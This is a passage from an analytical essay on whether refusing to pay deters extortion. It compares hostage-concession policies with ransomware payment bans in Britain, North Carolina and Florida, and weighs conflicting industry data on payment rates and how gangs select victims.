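A concession may also lead to kidnappings of people from other countries. Jenkins cites a 2015 study of jihadist kidnappings by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who found little sign that groups targeted particular nationalities. They acknowledge that ransoms may help groups expand their operations. If a French ransom pays for a larger gang that seizes any foreigners it finds, French policy also endangers Americans, and a comparison by nationality won't show this.

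Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals deter it, though he admits that his view is not firmly supported. Concessions could encourage kidnapping even where refusals don't deter it. A government's pledge to refuse may not reduce kidnappings if it had rarely conceded before, or if most of the kidnappers want publicity or money from private sources. If the same government began to concede regularly, it could still attract new kidnappers who wanted concessions.

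### Laws against paying ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs mostly want money, so they should be easier to deter than terrorists. They break into an organization's computers and lock its files until it pays. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. Some now skip the locking and rely on that threat alone, much like the crime boss.

On December 3, 2026, the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The ban isn't yet law and would be part of a National Security Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says it would cover hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs, among others. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* adds that organizations that pay could be fined, and that the ban should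 also cover threats to publish stolen data. Private companies outside critical infrastructure could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours. The government gave no timetable and didn't explain how it would enforce the ban, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*.

Two American states already have such laws. North Carolina's forbids state agencies and local governments to pay attackers or even communicate with them (quoted in Workplace Privacy Report's *North Carolina prohibits public sector entities from paying ransom*, 2022). This is close to the protection Schelling saw in being unavailable to negotiate. Florida's 2022 law bans payment but apparently not communication, and seems to leave out school districts and public universities, according to Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina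 in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms*. In 2022, StateScoop called both laws untested.

No published study yet seems to isolate the effect of a payment ban on the number of attacks. Such a study would have to compare public bodies in the two states with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect, using reliable counts of attacks that many victims prefer to hide. Reported attacks also vary widely without a ban. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment (accessible version)* (2025) shows that British organizations reported 132 ransomware incidents to the data protection regulator in the last quarter of 2022 and 511 in the second quarter of 2023. The Home Office warns that it may be unable to measure whether payments fall, because it doesn't know how many victims pay now.

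A ban on ransom payments could make attacks even harder to count, because a hospital that has paid illegally has good reason not to tell anyone it was attacked. The Institute for Security + Technology's *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (2024), written by the leaders of an industry and government task force, lists the effect on reporting among the concerns about a ban.

A law also makes a refusal credible only if the government will stand by it. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) summarizes a workshop at which 38 people, mostly from industry, discussed the British plan. Some thought that large private infrastructure companies would try to pay through subsidiaries or foreign offices. Others asked what ministers would do if refusing put lives at risk. If ministers allowed exceptions, gangs could insist that each victim qualified for one,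 much as a bomber could exploit an exception for disasters in Parfit's island case.

Such emergencies are plausible. In 2024, an attack on Synnovis, a pathology provider, led two London hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures.

### Fewer payments, but no fewer attacks

Even without bans, victims appear to be refusing more often. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. By its count, the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 62.8 per cent in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2025.

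Other companies' figures are very different. S-RM, a consultancy that helps victims respond to attacks, found that the share who paid rose from 14 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply*. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) cites the security company Proofpoint, which puts the share at 54 per cent worldwide and 58 per cent in Britain. In ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), Coveware, which also helps victims, says that only 19 per cent of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share it had recorded. The share rose slightly in the next quarter.

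| Data from | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2024 | 62.8% |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | 28% |
| S-RM | 2024 | 14% |
| S-RM | 2025 | 24% |
| Proofpoint | published July 2026 | 54% |
| Coveware | April–June 2026 | 19% |

The highest estimate of the share of victims who paid in 2024 is more than four times the lowest. S-RM and Coveware see only the victims who hire them, and these may be better prepared or better advised than the rest. Chainalysis and Coveware both show a long decline, but nobody can say with much confidence what share of all victims pays.

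Total ransomware payments have changed little. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis has traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it traces more. Chainalysis's total for 2024 grew in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. Meanwhile, the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 per cent.

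The rise in claimed attacks as refusals became more common is weak evidence against deterrence, because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who haven't paid. If gangs named every refuser and nobody else, a fall in the payment rate from 62.8 to 28 per cent would nearly double the number of claimed attacks even if the number of break-ins stayed the same.

Attacks can also remain profitable when most victims refuse. The median payment in 2025 was $59,556, up from $12,738 a year earlier. If 28 per cent of victims pay that much, a gang earns about $16,700 per attack on average, and it makes a profit if its average attack costs less than that. Its actual earnings per attack are probably higher, since a few victims pay far more than the median. The lowest payment rate in the table is well above the 4.8 per cent at which the crime boss would give up.

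Most of these refusals don't come from a policy like the mayor's, either. The mayor loses much more by refusing than by paying, but not every ransomware victim does. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which victims who paid averaged $5.06 million in costs and victims who didn't averaged $5.17 million. The first figure leaves out the ransom, so a victim who paid more than about $110,000 probably ended up worse off. The two groups may differ in other ways, but victims like these can decide to refuse by comparing the costs, without any commitment or unusual decision theory.

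Better backups are one reason. S-RM found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims had mostly usable backups, though 30 per cent of those with fully usable ones paid anyway. Backups can't stop a gang from publishing stolen data, but payment gets victims little in return, because they can't check that the gang has deleted its copy. Proofpoint found that 22 per cent of British victims who paid faced further extortion, and Coveware knows of one victim who paid eight times.

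### How attackers choose their victims

The British plan relies on gangs noticing who is allowed to pay. The Home Office argues that a gang's belief that its victim will pay is a key factor in its decision to invest in an attack, and that a ban would give Britain a reputation for not paying. But it rates the risk that gangs would attack private companies instead as low, because most attacks are opportunistic. These arguments conflict, because a ban protects the organisations it covers only if gangs choose victims by expected payment, and gangs that do so can move to companies that are still free to pay.

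Most of the evidence suggests that ransomware gangs break in wherever they can. British agencies concluded in 2023 that gangs gained most of their initial access opportunistically. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes Chainalysis as saying that attackers "remain highly opportunistic". One participant in the workshop that MacColl and colleagues describe doubted that criminals would understand how Britain defines critical infrastructure.

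Extortionists may gain little by selecting victims who are likely to pay. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P buys knowledge of an unknown flaw in widely used software, steals data from as many of the software's users as it can before anyone notices, and then extorts each one. In its first such campaign, in 2021, the flaw reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars and exposed more than 100 organizations. Coveware estimates that about a quarter of them paid, probably tens of millions of dollars in total. Once CL0P had bought the flaw, attacking another victim cost it almost nothing, so it had no reason to skip the ones that would refuse.

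Such a gang would barely notice a partial ban. Workshop participants estimated that Britain has a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. If Britain had 5 per cent, and the ban covered a fifth of those and every victim it covered stopped paying, a worldwide payment rate of 28 per cent would fall to about 27.7 per cent. MacColl, quoted in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), thought it would probably take a full ban to make criminals take notice.

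Some gangs do choose their victims carefully. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners at American law firms that several gangs are studying the partners' online profiles to trick them by email and phone. One gang, Silent Ransom Group, threatens to publish confidential legal files. Its success helped push the average payment among Coveware's clients to about $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, although the median was only $150,000. These attacks take more work per victim, so the gangs have more to gain from predicting who will pay.

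A firm known to refuse might therefore be safer from Silent Ransom Group than from CL0P. But firms have tended to pay quietly, as Carl does when he thinks nobody will find out. Leaked messages from the gang have since identified several victims who paid to keep their cases secret.

A gang can also break in indiscriminately and become selective later. Once it has read a victim's files, it can judge how much the victim has to lose and whether the victim can legally pay. It might then spend less effort on a British council than on a company, but by then the council may already have lost access to its computers. A ransomware gang often does much of the harm before it predicts whether the victim will pay, unlike the blackmailer in the mayor's game, who does no harm if he expects a refusal.

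### Which premises the evidence tests

None of this evidence tests the whole deterrence argument at once, but each part bears on one or more of its five premises:

| Premise | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A refused threat costs the blackmailer something | Kidnappings for publicity in Uruguay; CL0P's mass thefts | False for some terrorists; the cost is close to zero for some gangs |
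| The blackmailer forecasts the victim's policy | Nationalities of hostages; ransomware break-ins | Many attackers make no forecast before they act |
| She threatens only if the forecast makes it pay | Brandt and colleagues; Argentina's executives; American law firms | Some attackers do follow the money |
| The victim would in fact refuse | Arms sales to Iran; concession rates by nationality | Governments have given way, or others have paid for them |
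| Threats that come anyway do less harm than refusing saves | Fates of hostages, compared with the number of extra kidnappings | Depends on why American hostages fare so badly |

Testing the last premise requires combining the rival studies. If jihadist groups kidnapped 100 people whose government refuses to concede, 75 of them would not come home at the American rate. If the government conceded instead, the highest estimate from Brandt and colleagues implies 187 kidnappings. At the European Union's rate, about 36 of those hostages would not come home. Refusing would therefore prevent 87 kidnappings but leave about twice as many people dead or in captivity.

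This assumes that policy explains the whole difference between American and European outcomes. Jenkins thinks jihadists' hatred of the United States is a major cause. If policy explained less than about 30 per cent of the difference, refusing would save more hostages than it lost. Britain's figures don't settle how much policy explains, because Britain also fought in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The calculation also leaves out people who never become hostages. The money buys weapons, and Jenkins suggests thinking of each ransom as the number of AK-47s it would buy. Those weapons may kill people from countries that had no say in whether to pay.
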